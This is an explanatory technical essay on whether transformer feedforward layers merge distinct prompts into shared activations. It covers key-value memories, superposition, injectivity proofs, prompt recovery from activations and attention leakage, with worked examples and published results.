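# Whether transformer feedforward layers merge distinct inputs into shared outputs, and what this means for factual recall

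## The transformer block and the claim about its feedforward layers

Nearly all large language models are transformers, neural networks that predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text from the tokens before it. A transformer passes the tokens through a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention layer, which moves information between positions in the text, and a feedforward layer (also known as an MLP), which processes each position separately. One conjecture is that the feedforward layers pull different inputs towards the same output. On this view, two descriptions of Albert Einstein that share almost no words would start out as quite different internal states, and the feedforward layers would bring those states closer together until both lead to his name.

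The conjecture bears on how language models recall facts. If it holds, recall is somewhat like completing a memory from a partial cue, in that many different inputs lead to the same state inside the network. If it fails, the states may stay far apart throughout the network, and the answers agree only because the last step ignores the remaining differences. The model prints "Albert Einstein" in both cases, so its output alone can't distinguish them.

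### One position in one block

Take a single token position, say the last one in the prompt "The Colosseum is in". At every layer the model holds one vector there, $h$, with a few hundred entries in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, treat this vector as a channel between layers and call it the residual stream. It is the sum of the token's embedding (the vector that the model looks up for that token at the start) and the outputs of all the layers so far. No layer replaces $h$. Each one computes something and adds it:

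$$h' = h + \sum_k a_k, \qquad h'' = h' + F(h')$$

Here the $a_k$ are the outputs of the attention heads, which also depend on earlier positions, and $F$ is the feedforward layer. After the last block, multiplying the vector by one more matrix gives a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Real models also rescale the vector to a standard size before passing it to a layer, a step called layer normalisation.

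An attention head computes a value vector $W_V h_j$ for every position $j$ up to the current position $i$, takes a weighted average of these vectors, and multiplies the average by an output matrix:

$$a_i = W_O \sum_j A_{ij} W_V h_j, \qquad A_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\left(h_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K h_j\right)$$

The softmax turns raw scores into positive weights that sum to one. The matrix product $W_Q^\top W_K$, called the QK circuit, determines where the head reads from, and $W_O W_V$, the OV circuit, determines what it copies.

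The QK circuit passes only the weight $A_{ij}$ to the OV circuit, a single number for each pair of positions. In the small attention-only models that Elhage and colleagues analyzed, the effect of a source token at a given weight depends only on that token. So if a head attends to the word "German" with weight 0.6, it adds the same vector to the current position regardless of what about that position produced the 0.6.

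The feedforward layer has no access to other positions at all. Leaving out constant terms, it computes

$$F(h) = W_{out}\,\sigma(W_{in} h)$$

The matrix $W_{in}$ maps $h$ to a longer vector, typically four times as long. The function $\sigma$ is then applied to each entry separately. A common choice is ReLU, which sets negative entries to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. $W_{out}$ then maps the result back to a vector of the same length as $h$.

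### Feedforward layers as key-value memories

By the count of Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, these layers hold about two thirds of a transformer's parameters, and yet most earlier work had looked at attention. They proposed to read the layer as a memory. Each row of $W_{in}$ is a key $k_i$, whose product with $h$ is large when $h$ contains a certain pattern. The matching column of $W_{out}$ is a value $v_i$, the vector that the layer writes when the key responds. Written this way, the layer is a sum over its memories:

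$$F(h) = \sum_i \sigma(k_i \cdot h)\, v_i$$

"Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories" tested whether the keys detect recognisable patterns, using a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text with 4,096 keys in each layer. The researchers drew ten keys per layer at random, collected the 25 text beginnings from the training data that activated each key most strongly, and asked graduate students to look for patterns in them. The students found at least one pattern for every key, and 3.6 on average. One key in the first layer responded to texts ending in the word "substitutes". A key in the last layer responded to texts about television shows, even though their wording had little in common. Keys in the lower layers generally responded to surface wording, and those in the upper layers to topic.

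A single key therefore groups many different texts, which modestly supports the conjecture. The other results are less clear. The researchers converted each value into a ranking of the vocabulary and checked whether its top token was the word that came next in the key's strongest example. The two almost never matched in the lower ten layers. In the upper layers the match rate rose to 3.5 percent, far above the 0.0004 percent expected by chance but still low. A typical input also activated between 10 and 50 percent of a layer's memories at once, and in at least 68 percent of cases the layer's top prediction differed from that of every individual memory in it. A feedforward layer therefore blends hundreds of memories and rarely looks up just one.

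An invented case with three dimensions helps to show what shared values do and don't achieve. Let the first entry of $h$ stand for the clue "physicist with wacky hair", the second for the clue "general relativity", and the third for "Einstein". One key detects the first entry and another key detects the second. The hair prompt arrives as (1, 0, 0) and the relativity prompt as (0, 1, 0), a distance of 1.41 apart. What happens next depends on the values:

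| Values written by the two keys | Hair prompt afterwards | Relativity prompt afterwards | Distance afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 2) and (0, 0, 2) | (1, 0, 2) | (0, 1, 2) | 1.41 |
| (−½, 0, 2) and (0, −½, 2) | (½, 0, 2) | (0, ½, 2) | 0.71 |
| (−1, 0, 2) and (0, −1, 2) | (0, 0, 2) | (0, 0, 2) | 0 |

In the top row, the layer produces the same output vector for both patterns. The activations still differ afterward, because the layer adds this output to $h$, which leaves the difference between them unchanged. The addition does make the activations point in more similar directions (the cosine of the angle between them rises from 0 to 0.8). A later layer that reads only the third entry cannot distinguish the prompts, but one that reads the first two entries still can.

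For the activations themselves to move closer, the layer has to subtract some of what distinguishes them. The middle row shows contraction, where the vectors end up closer but not equal. Only the bottom row shows exact merging, where two different inputs produce the same activation. Some real neurons may erase information in this way. Elhage and colleagues noticed feedforward neurons whose input and output weights point in nearly opposite directions, and tentatively suggested that these neurons clear old information out of the residual stream.

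The key-value interpretation comes from work on a fairly small model with the simple two-matrix layer. Many current models, including the Llama family, use a gated layer with three matrices, as *MemoryLLM* (2026) explains. The same paper objects that keys respond to vectors that already depend on context, so the pattern that activates a key can change from one text to another. The gate itself is not much of an obstacle to the interpretation. In *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) write the gated layer as the same sum over values, except that each coefficient is a product of two numbers.

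They then tested this interpretation on versions of Gemma-2, Llama-3.1, GPT-2 and Pythia. They compared the layers' own keys with sparse autoencoders, separate networks that researchers train to break activations into interpretable features, and the two scored in about the same range. Some of those scores should be treated with caution, though. One test measures whether a handful of features can predict a property such as sentiment. In a middle layer of the smaller Gemma model, the keys scored 0.827 and the autoencoder 0.846, but a model with random, untrained weights scored 0.798, so the test can't be measuring much that the model learned.

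### Superposition, patching and the parts of a fact

The conjecture also assumes that the residual stream contains unwanted signal to clean up. One source, unrelated to attention, is superposition, in which a model represents more features than its vectors have dimensions by giving the features slightly overlapping directions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. The networks kept only the two most important features when the features were active most of the time, but stored more than two, with some overlap, when the features were rarely active.

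This causes interference, in which one active feature looks like several others being slightly active. Suppose that five features have directions spread evenly around a circle, 72 degrees apart. Switching on one feature at strength 1 then gives a false reading of 0.31 on each of its two neighbours. Subtracting 0.31 from every reading before applying a ReLU reduces the neighbours to zero and leaves the true feature at 0.69. A feedforward layer has the parts to do this, which is one reason to take the idea of noise removal seriously. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) describe the effect of interference on a network's weights as a central issue for anyone who wants to understand a model as a whole and not one example at a time.

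To find out which part of a network carries which information, researchers often use activation patching, which replaces an activation in one run with the corresponding activation from another run and measures how the output changes. In an example from *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024), the model first runs on "The Louvre is in", and its activations are saved. It then runs on "The Colosseum is in", but with one activation, such as the output of one feedforward layer, overwritten by the saved one. If the score for "Paris" rises and the score for "Rome" falls, that activation carried information about which landmark the prompt named. The method detects only information that differs between the two prompts, so it misses components that recognise English or register that the answer must be a place.

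Their example also shows the three parts into which the literature divides a fact. In "The Colosseum is in the city of", the subject is the Colosseum, the relation is the city where something stands, and the attribute is Rome. Replacing the Colosseum with the Louvre changes the subject, while replacing "city" with "country" changes the relation. Many subjects can share one attribute. The Colosseum and the Pantheon, for example, are both in Rome. A model can answer "Rome" for both without merging them, and it needs to keep them distinct to answer other questions, such as which of the two is an amphitheatre.

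### The comment of September 2024

The conjecture appeared on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and artificial intelligence, in a comment on the post *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*. The post reports that within certain regions, small changes to a model's activations hardly affect its output. The commenter wrote that, according to an old hypothesis, feedforward networks "create little attractor basins". An attractor basin here is a region of activation space whose points move closer together as they pass through later layers.

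The commenter gave two reasons. The first was that the QK circuit passes the OV circuit very little information about what the other positions contain, so attention layers add noise to the residual stream. Presumably the feedforward layers would then have to remove it. The second, which the commenter offered as a guess, was that a model often has to infer a concept from little evidence. The commenter's example was two unfinished sentences that both lead to "Albert Einstein". One begins "The German physicist with the wacky hair", and the other stops just before naming the person who first set out general relativity. The commenter thought the two prompts would probably land in different parts of one basin and then converge.

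This was an informal conjecture, a few sentences long, with no experiment to support it. Another reader in the thread asked whether the stable regions fit an interpretation of attention as a Hopfield network, a classic model of associative memory, which would put at least part of the convergence in the attention layers instead. Jett Janiak, first author of the paper on stable regions, did not single out the feedforward layers and suggested that the regions become more stable during training because models learn to correct errors from superposition or other noise.

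The commenter did propose a test. Take the derivative of the output with respect to the input as usual, then take it again with part of the network frozen, that is, with the activations of that part held at their original values while the input changes. For a single feedforward layer this is easy to write down. Let $J$ be the Jacobian of $F$, the matrix of derivatives that says how much the layer's output changes for small changes of $h$. Then

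$$\text{normal: } \frac{d(h + F(h))}{dh} = I + J, \qquad \text{frozen: } I$$

The layer damps a small change if the change comes out shorter under $I + J$ than under $I$, and amplifies it if it comes out longer. The commenter called the method differential optimization. A forum post on agents and optimisers, *Differential Optimization Reframes and Generalizes Utility-Maximization*, uses the same term for a quantity that is high when freezing one part of a causal network makes a later variable depend much more on an earlier one. This fits the commenter's prediction of positive values inside a basin, a large negative value at the border, and positive values again in the next basin. The comment has no formula, but the logarithm of the ratio of the frozen derivative's size to the normal derivative's size would follow this pattern.

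However, derivatives only describe small changes around one point, and the two Einstein prompts are probably not close together. In the middle row of the table, the layer halves the distance between the prompts. But a small change to the first entry of the hair prompt changes the output by about twice as much, because a stronger clue also makes the layer write more "Einstein". The derivative test would show amplification in that direction. The test could also fail in the opposite way, because a layer could damp every small change around each prompt and still leave the two prompts in separate basins.

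It therefore makes sense to take the comment apart into three claims, since each could be true without the other two.

The narrow link between the QK and OV circuits is not enough to show that attention adds noise, because a head can copy crude information that still helps the prediction. Supporting the claim would require evidence that heads write information that is useless or harmful to the prediction at the position that receives it.

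The claim that feedforward layers remove noise is partly about where in the model the noise is removed. A model's output might stay the same under small disturbances because of its attention layers, layer normalisation or the final choice of a token. Only an experiment that separates these effects from those of the feedforward layers can show that the feedforward layers are responsible. The claim could also hold if all the noise came from superposition and none from attention.

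Evidence that different clues converge inside the network has to come from activations in the middle layers, at a point where the model could still have kept the prompts apart. The shared answer "Albert Einstein" doesn't show convergence, because the top row of the table yields the same answer even though the distance between the prompts hasn't shrunk at all.

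## The proof that different prompts keep different activations

The strongest form of the conjecture implies that the two Einstein prompts reach exactly the same activation somewhere in the network. A 2025 theorem rules this out for nearly all language models of the usual design. But the two prompts could still get the same output from a feedforward layer, have extremely similar activations, or lead to the same next token.

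### When a feedforward layer can merge two activations

Let $x$ and $y$ be the activations of two prompts just before a feedforward layer $F$. The layer adds $F(x)$ to one and $F(y)$ to the other, so afterwards they differ by

$$(x + F(x)) - (y + F(y)) = (x - y) + (F(x) - F(y))$$

This is zero only if $F(x) - F(y) = y - x$, so the layer's two outputs must differ by exactly as much as its inputs do, in the opposite direction. If the outputs are equal, the difference stays the same, as in the Einstein example. "Pulling different inputs towards the same output" could therefore mean that the layer's outputs are equal or that the activations after the addition are equal, but a single layer cannot do both for the same pair of different inputs.

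It also follows that a layer can't merge distinct inputs if its output always changes by less than its input does. If the output changes by at most a fraction $L$ of the change in the input, with $L$ below 1, the distance between two inputs after the addition is at least $(1 - L)$ times the distance before. A layer with $L = 0.5$ can at most halve a distance, and shrinking one a hundredfold requires an $L$ of at least 0.99.

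A one-dimensional example with four ReLU neurons shows all of these cases. Writing $R$ for ReLU, let

$$F(h) = 0.5 - R(h+1.5) + 2R(h+0.5) - 2R(h-0.5) + R(h-1.5)$$

Between −0.5 and 0.5, $F$ rises with slope 1, so $h + F(h)$ equals $2h$. Between 0.5 and 1.5, its slope is −1, which cancels every change in $h$, so $h + F(h)$ is always 1. Likewise, $h + F(h)$ is always −1 when $h$ is between −1.5 and −0.5. Beyond ±1.5, $F$ is constant and shifts $h$ towards zero by 0.5. Suppose also that the model prints one token if the final number is positive and another if it is negative.

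| Inputs | Layer outputs $F$ | After the addition | Distance before and after | Case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 and 2.0 | −0.5 and −0.5 | 1.1 and 1.5 | 0.4, 0.4 | Equal layer outputs |
| 0.7 and 1.3 | 0.3 and −0.3 | 1 and 1 | 0.6, 0 | Exact merging |
| 0.1 and 0.4 | 0.1 and 0.4 | 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.3, 0.6 | Same token, although further apart |
| 0.1 and −0.1 | 0.1 and −0.1 | 0.2 and −0.2 | 0.2, 0.4 | Different tokens, pushed apart |

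A stack of such layers turns an input of 0.1 into 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and then 1, where it stays. With enough layers, every positive input ends at 1 and every negative input at −1. These are the commenter's attractor basins in one dimension, with the border at zero. Four neurons per layer are enough to build them, but this doesn't show whether training ever produces them.

A small change in the weights can break the exact merging. Changing the third neuron's output weight from −2 to −1.99 changes the slope of $F$ between 0.5 and 1.5 from −1 to −0.99. The inputs 0.7 and 1.3 then give 1.002 and 1.008. These outputs are a hundred times closer together than the inputs, so for most practical purposes the two have merged, but they still differ. This pair merges exactly only when the slope is −1, though any slope close to −1 gives strong contraction.

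### Random ReLU layers at the usual width

A function is injective if it never gives the same output for two different inputs. Whether a ReLU layer is injective depends on its width. For any input, only the active neurons (those with positive outputs) carry information. If the input has $n$ entries and fewer than $n$ neurons are active, the input can change slightly in some direction without changing the output.

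In a layer with random weights and no constant terms, a typical input activates half of the neurons. For an input with $n$ entries, that makes $2n$ active neurons at the usual fourfold width, but injectivity requires at least $n$ active neurons for every possible input. *Globally Injective ReLU Networks* (2020) proves that large layers with Gaussian random weights almost always fail this requirement below about 3.4 neurons per input entry. *Injectivity of ReLU networks* (Maillard, Bandeira and colleagues, 2023) uses non-rigorous methods from statistical physics to predict a sharp threshold near 6.7. *The injectivity threshold of a Gaussian ReLU layer* (Xie, 2026) proves that the sharp threshold exists and is at least 4 and below 7, and estimates it numerically at 6.698.

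By that estimate, the usual width is too small. An activation with 1,000 entries would need about 6,700 random neurons, and the standard design has 4,000. The proven bounds alone don't quite settle the fourfold case, since they allow a threshold of exactly 4. The threshold applies only to random weights. As Xie points out, a layer that computes both $R(x)$ and $R(-x)$ is injective with just two neurons per entry, because subtracting the second from the first gives back $x$. Deeper layers in a stack of ReLU layers seem to need much less expansion. *Deep ReLU networks* (2024) estimates that the first layer needs to expand its input 6.70 times, the second 1.23 times and the fourth 1.07 times.

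This suggests that a randomly initialised feedforward layer gives some different inputs the same output. By the residual condition, equal layer outputs don't bring the two activations any closer, so the shared output doesn't support the conjecture.

### The theorem and its proof

All this concerns arbitrary vectors, but a language model receives only text. A fixed vocabulary and a maximum length allow only finitely many prompts, so their activations are isolated points in a continuous space. The layers may well merge some pairs of vectors without any two prompts producing such a pair. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) likewise notes that the parts of a transformer are not injective on arbitrary inputs, but that the model can still be inverted in practice if the inputs are restricted to real text.

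Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that with probability one, no two different prompts have the same final-layer activation at their last token. The last token matters because it is the only position that has access to the whole prompt. (At earlier positions, prompts that begin with the same words share activations exactly.) The proof makes these assumptions:

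- The activation function and all other components are analytic, which means that near every point they equal a convergent power series. GELU, tanh and the SwiGLU function in Llama qualify, but ReLU does not.
- The initial weights come from a continuous random distribution, such as a Gaussian.
- Training consists of a finite number of gradient descent steps, with step sizes between 0 and 1.
- Each block has at least one attention head, and activations have at least four entries.

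The argument begins with two fixed prompts, $s$ and $s'$, and treats the model's weights $\theta$ as the variable. Let $r(s; \theta)$ be the final activation for $s$, and consider the squared distance

$$D(\theta) = \lVert r(s; \theta) - r(s'; \theta) \rVert^2$$

This function is analytic too, because sums, products and compositions of analytic functions are analytic. An analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, such as a few curves in a plane. Random weights drawn from a continuous distribution fall in such a set with probability zero.

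A network with a single weight $w$ shows why the condition on the activation function matters. With tanh, the inputs 1 and 2 produce the outputs $\tanh(w)$ and $\tanh(2w)$, which are equal only if $w$ is 0. With ReLU, both outputs are 0 for every negative $w$, so half of all random weights produce a collision. The proof therefore can't rely on the same reasoning for ReLU transformers, though they may still keep prompts distinct, since attention and the residual stream can also carry the difference.

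To show that $D$ is not zero everywhere, it is enough to find one choice of weights that gives the two prompts different activations. If the prompts differ in length or in their last token, Nikolaou and colleagues switch off all the layers and choose embeddings that differ. If the prompts differ only at earlier positions, they set one attention head in the first block to copy the first mismatch to the last position. The feedforward layers output zero in both constructions, so the theorem doesn't depend on anything specific that these layers do. For each pair of prompts, the weights that produce identical activations therefore form a set with no volume, and since there are only finitely many pairs, the union of these sets has no volume either.

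Training could undo this only if it squeezed a region of possible weights that has volume onto a set that has none. With one weight and the loss $\theta^2/2$, a gradient step of size 1 would do just that, since it turns every starting weight into $\theta - \theta = 0$. To exclude such cases, the researchers look at the determinant of the step's Jacobian, which measures how the step stretches or squeezes volumes. It is again an analytic function, so one point where it isn't zero suffices. They choose the point where all weights are zero. The eigenvalues that they derive there give a determinant of

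$$(1 - \eta^2 \lVert w \rVert^2)^d$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, $d$ is the number of entries in an activation, and $w$ is now the difference between a uniform distribution over the vocabulary and the training target. The length of $w$ is always below 1, so the determinant is positive for any step size between 0 and 1. Each step therefore leaves the weights with a continuous distribution, and a collision still has probability zero after the last one.

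The result holds for a finite number of training steps and gives no minimum distance between the activations of different prompts. In the one-weight example, a step size of 0.5 halves the weight at each step. The weight never reaches zero, but after thirty steps it is about a billionth of its original value. Training could in principle bring two prompts' activations closer together in the same way without making them identical.

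### Where the proof stops

*Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) extends the theorem and gives the most careful account of its limits. It treats each layer separately and shows that either some pair of prompts collides there for every choice of weights, or almost no choice of weights produces a collision. The construction with one attention head rules out the first possibility for any layer after the first block's attention has run. The theorem's conclusion therefore also applies in the middle of the network, where merging would have to happen for the conjecture to be true.

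Von Strauss's formal proof does not cover ReLU models. He also excludes training that uses low-precision updates or clips weights or gradients, although gradient clipping is standard practice for large models. Developers also tend to use Adam, an optimiser that rescales each step, rather than plain gradient descent. He argues that Adam also satisfies the conditions in an idealised setting, but he proves his lemma only for plain gradient descent.

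A more basic gap is that computers store numbers with finite precision, so there are only finitely many possible weights and "probability zero" no longer applies directly. Rounding can also make different activations equal. Two consecutive layers from the −0.99 example turn 0.7 and 1.3 into about 1.00502 and 1.00508. In bf16, a common 16-bit format, the next number after 1 is about 1.0078, and both values round to it.

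Rounding keeps different activations different if it moves each one by less than half the distance to its nearest neighbour. Von Strauss derives that rounding activations with $d$ entries to a grid with spacing $\delta$ meets this condition if $\delta$ is less than the smallest distance between activations divided by $\sqrt{d}$. He tested this kind of rounding on Llama-3 and Qwen models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, using up to 100,000 texts from film reviews and web pages. He found no collisions in the original bf16 activations or after rounding them to 8 bits. At 4 bits, 1,713 pairs of prompts collided in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, mostly in the deeper layers. The rounding was deliberately crude, with one scale for each layer, and he applied it to activations that the model had already computed. The collisions therefore show how much rounding makes activations collide, but they aren't evidence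 that the model itself merges prompts.

### The search for collisions

Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions directly. They took 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web text, a mixed text collection and Python code, and compared the last-token activations of all roughly 5 billion pairs. The models included three sizes each of GPT-2 and Gemma 3, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Phi-4-mini and the small TinyStories-33M. No model produced a collision, and the smallest distances were far above their collision threshold of 0.000001.

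In the general sample, the closest pairs were nearly identical snippets of code, often differing only in line breaks at the end. The researchers found no clearly different prompts that came as close. This is only weak evidence against the conjecture, because a random sample of web text probably contains few pairs like the two Einstein prompts, which have different wording but the same answer.

Another of their tests comes closer to that case. The researchers ended each of 10,000 different 50-token Wikipedia passages with the same request to complete the sentence about the quick brown fox and the lazy dog. The next token is "dog" every time. The table compares the smallest distances in this test with those in the general sample.

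| Model | Prompts | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | General sample | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.620 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | All continue with "dog" | 0.046 | 0.733 | 6.227 |
| Mistral-7B | General sample | 0.002 | 0.187 | 1.274 |
| Mistral-7B | All continue with "dog" | 0.012 | 0.265 | 3.494 |
| Phi-4-mini | General sample | 0.014 | 1.336 | 9.020 |
| Phi-4-mini | All continue with "dog" | 0.087 | 2.302 | 18.913 |

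So prompts with the same next token can have different activations, even in the last layer. We can't learn much about contraction from this test, though. The "dog" prompts have larger minimum distances than the general sample, but the general sample contains near-duplicates and about a hundred times as many pairs, both of which tend to lower the minimum. A more useful test would compare prompts that share an answer with prompts that differ from each other just as much but have different answers.

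Activations generally get longer as they pass through a model, and all distances grow with them, so the growth from left to right doesn't mean that the layers push prompts apart. When von Strauss divided the distances by the average activation length at each layer, the separation between the closest prompts stayed roughly the same throughout the network. He also found that activations moved less per changed token in longer prompts, and he interpreted this as stronger contraction. But two unrelated texts of 512 tokens differ at nearly every position, so the number of changed tokens rises with prompt length even if the distance between the activations doesn't. That alone could explain most of the effect.

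For a more exhaustive check, Nikolaou and colleagues took the ten prompts with the closest activations and extended each with every token in the vocabulary. They reported more than 343 billion comparisons per model, for GPT-2 Small and Gemma-3-1B, and again found no collision. That figure fits Gemma's vocabulary, but GPT-2's is about a fifth the size and would give roughly 13 billion. The check still covers only a tiny share of all possible prompts.

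They also repeated the search on models with weights rounded to 8 or 4 bits and found no collisions. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest final distance rose from 1.274 to 2.281 at 4 bits. (The 1.274 is about twice the value in the main search, presumably because the prompts were different.) These results are consistent with the 1,713 collisions from rounding activations, because rounding the weights produces a slightly different model that still computes its activations at higher precision, while rounding the activations directly changes the distances between them.

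### Recovering the prompt

If no two prompts share an activation, one can in principle work out the prompt from the activation. Nikolaou and colleagues built an algorithm for this, SipIt, which uses the activations at every position in one layer to recover the text from left to right. At each position, it appends a candidate token to the text found so far, runs the model, and checks whether the result matches the recorded activation. It uses gradients to choose which candidates to try first, but in the worst case it has to try the whole vocabulary at every position.

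On GPT-2 Small, SipIt exactly recovered all 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, taking 28 seconds on average. Trying tokens in random order took over an hour. SipIt also recovered 50 short prompts from 4-bit versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, trying on average less than 0.22 percent of the vocabulary at each position.

This is an impressive demonstration that activations can leak private text, but it is weaker evidence against merging than it may seem. SipIt needs the activation at each token's own position, where the model first put that token's embedding. The conjecture concerns what remains of the whole prompt at the last position. The theorem implies that this single activation also identifies the prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient way to recover the prompt from it to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), which also starts from the activations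 at all positions, likewise treats it as settled that only one input fits them in GPT-2, and treats finding that input efficiently as the hard part.

### From activations to predictions

Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) extend the theorem from activations to the model's output probabilities in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*. The extension needs its own argument because the final softmax gives the same probabilities if every logit rises by the same amount, so different activations could produce identical probabilities. The researchers argue that two different prompts still produce identical output probabilities with probability zero, under the same conditions as before. The extension has all the gaps of the original theorem, including the one about finite precision.

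This result was needed to study how a hidden instruction affects a model's output. In the main experiment, a model instructed to love cats, or one of three other animals, continued sequences of numbers. The study's method reconstructed an instruction from the numbers alone, and that instruction named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. Its wording was usually similar to the original but not identical. Still, the experiment shows that a prompt can leave measurable traces even in answers on an unrelated subject.

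If the extension holds, the two Einstein prompts can lead to "the same prediction" only in the sense that the most likely next token is the same, because the exact probabilities must differ. For example, the probability of "Albert" might be 0.91 after one prompt and 0.92 after the other.

For models that meet its conditions, the theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues shows that neither the feedforward layers nor any other part of the network merges the Einstein prompts exactly. It leaves open whether the feedforward layers bring the prompts so close together that no later layer can use the difference, and only measurements on trained models can settle that. The −0.99 layer satisfies everything the theorem requires for 0.7 and 1.3, yet ten of them in a row would shrink the distance between those inputs by a factor of $10^{20}$. So Nikolaou and colleagues seem to go too far when they take the theorem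 to challenge the idea that networks learn by compressing their inputs layer by layer.

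## What attention lets into the residual stream

The commenter's case for noise removal starts with the claim that the QK circuit passes so little information to the OV circuit that attention layers inevitably write unwanted content into the residual stream. Within a single head, the QK circuit does pass little information to the OV circuit, but how much unwanted content gets through depends mainly on how much the irrelevant tokens have in common.

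### One weight for each source

Under the attention equations, the activation at the destination can scale the vector a head copies from a source token, but can't change its direction. Suppose the token "German" carries one feature for nationality and another for the German language, and a head copies the first at full strength and the second at half strength. If the destination gives the token an attention weight of 0.6, it receives 0.6 of nationality and 0.3 of language. At a weight of 0.2, it receives 0.2 and 0.1. The destination always receives half as much of the language feature as of the nationality feature, even when only nationality helps to predict the next token.

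The weight also does not show why the head attended to the token. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, split attention scores into contributions from pairs of features, one at the destination and one at the source. They found that when Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a text that mentions "Aunt Mary Sue" and later stops at "Aunt Mary", two matches draw the relevant heads to "Sue". A "Mary" feature at the destination matches a feature at the source for tokens that follow "Mary", and features for the names of aunts and uncles at both positions match each other. Both matches add to the same score, so the OV circuit would copy the same thing whichever match had produced the score.

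However, a layer has many heads, each with its own attention weights and OV circuit. GPT-2 small has 12 per layer, so a destination receives a mixture of 12 fixed maps of each source and partly determines the proportions. In the example, a second head could cancel the language feature by writing its negative. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention*, report preliminary evidence that models do combine heads. They trained a replacement for an attention layer of an 18-layer model, with 100,000 features that could each move through a weighted combination of heads. When they restricted each feature to one head, the replacement usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy. They also found signs that models coordinate where information comes from with what gets copied. The narrow link therefore restricts a whole layer much less than it restricts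 one head.

### How much irrelevant content gets through

The softmax gives every token some positive weight, so a head can't ignore the irrelevant ones completely. Say the relevant token has a score 5 above all the others, which have equal scores. Among $n$ tokens it then gets the weight

$$\frac{e^5}{e^5 + n - 1}$$

This is 0.60 for 100 tokens and 0.13 for 1,000. The effect of the remaining weight depends on what the other tokens write. If each of them writes a vector of length 1, the two extreme cases are:

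| Tokens | Weight on the relevant token | Weight on all others | Length of the leak if the others write the same vector | Length of the leak if they write independent vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| 1,000 | 0.13 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.03 |

Independent vectors mostly cancel when added, because the length of their sum grows with the square root of their number, while identical vectors don't cancel. To keep an attention weight of 0.60 among 1,000 tokens, the relevant token would need an attention score about 7.3 above the rest.

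Most real text probably falls between these cases. If each irrelevant token writes a vector that is random except for a component of 0.3 in a common direction, such as "this text is about physics", then with 100 tokens the common part of the leak has a length of 0.12 and the random part is still only about 0.04. The average therefore keeps mainly what the tokens share.

Attention can leak information from many tokens into the residual stream, and what those tokens have in common is often useful. After "The German physicist with the wacky hair", a diffuse signal about physics makes "Einstein" more likely, and a feedforward layer that removed it would make the prediction worse. But when the model has to recall one city's code number from a list of cities and their codes, the entries all look alike, so the leak makes wrong numbers more likely. A leak is noise at a given position if the model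 would, on average, predict better there without it, so the same vector can be noise at one position and useful context at another.

We can't tell from attention weights alone which of the two it is, or even how much a head writes to the residual stream, because a large weight on a token with a tiny value vector adds almost nothing.

Layer normalisation also lets irrelevant content interfere, because it rescales the whole activation. Unrelated content that makes the activation longer therefore shrinks the part that the head uses. If this reduced all scores by 10 percent, the gap of 5 would become 4.5, and the weight on the relevant token among 100 would fall from 0.60 to 0.48. Menary, Kaski and Freitas (2024), in *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces*, tested this sensitivity in models they trained to add numbers. When they artificially changed activation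 lengths by up to 10 percent, heads that focused on one token switched to a different one about 1 percent of the time. They did not observe such switches without the intervention, and they expect a fully trained model to cope with this sensitivity on familiar inputs.

### Gates on the output of attention

If the narrow link does real damage, widening it should help. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) widened it in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*. They added a gate that multiplies each entry of a head's averaged values by a number between 0 and 1, computed from the activation at the destination. The gate can therefore suppress the parts of the average that don't suit the destination before the head writes it to the residual stream.

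The experiments compared gates in different places, using models with 15 billion parameters (2.54 billion active for any one token) trained on 400 billion tokens. Perplexity measures how uncertain the model is about the next token, so lower is better.

| Gate | What the multipliers depend on | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 6.026 |
| One multiplier per entry, fixed after training | Nothing | 5.917 |
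| One per head, on the values | Source | 5.808 |
| One per entry, on the values | Source | 5.820 |
| One per head, on the averaged output | Destination | 5.792 |
| One per entry, on the averaged output | Destination | 5.761 |

The last gate gave the largest improvement, lowering perplexity by 0.265. Adding a similar or larger number of parameters elsewhere lowered it to 5.953 at best. The gate's multipliers averaged 0.116, with many close to zero. When Qiu and colleagues kept the multipliers from going below 0.5, perplexity rose to 5.900. The gate's ability to shut almost completely therefore seems to matter, which fits the idea that heads collect a lot of material that is better discarded.

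The other rows fit the commenter's explanation less well. A gate that depends only on the source achieved most of the improvement without information about what would help at the destination. With one multiplier per head, moving the gate from source to destination improved perplexity by only 0.016. Much of the unwanted material therefore seems to be unwanted nearly everywhere, and the model can detect it before attention copies it to any destination.

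Multiplying by a constant is a linear operation that the model could reproduce by changing $W_O$, so a fixed multiplier doesn't let the layer compute anything new. Its improvement of 0.109, about 40 percent of the total, must come from easier training or chance differences between runs, not from the added non-linearity that Qiu and colleagues credit. Easier training is a plausible explanation for the other gates' improvements too. In 48-layer models, doubling the learning rate raised the ungated model's perplexity from 7.421 to 9.195, but the gated model's only from 7.288 to 7.325.

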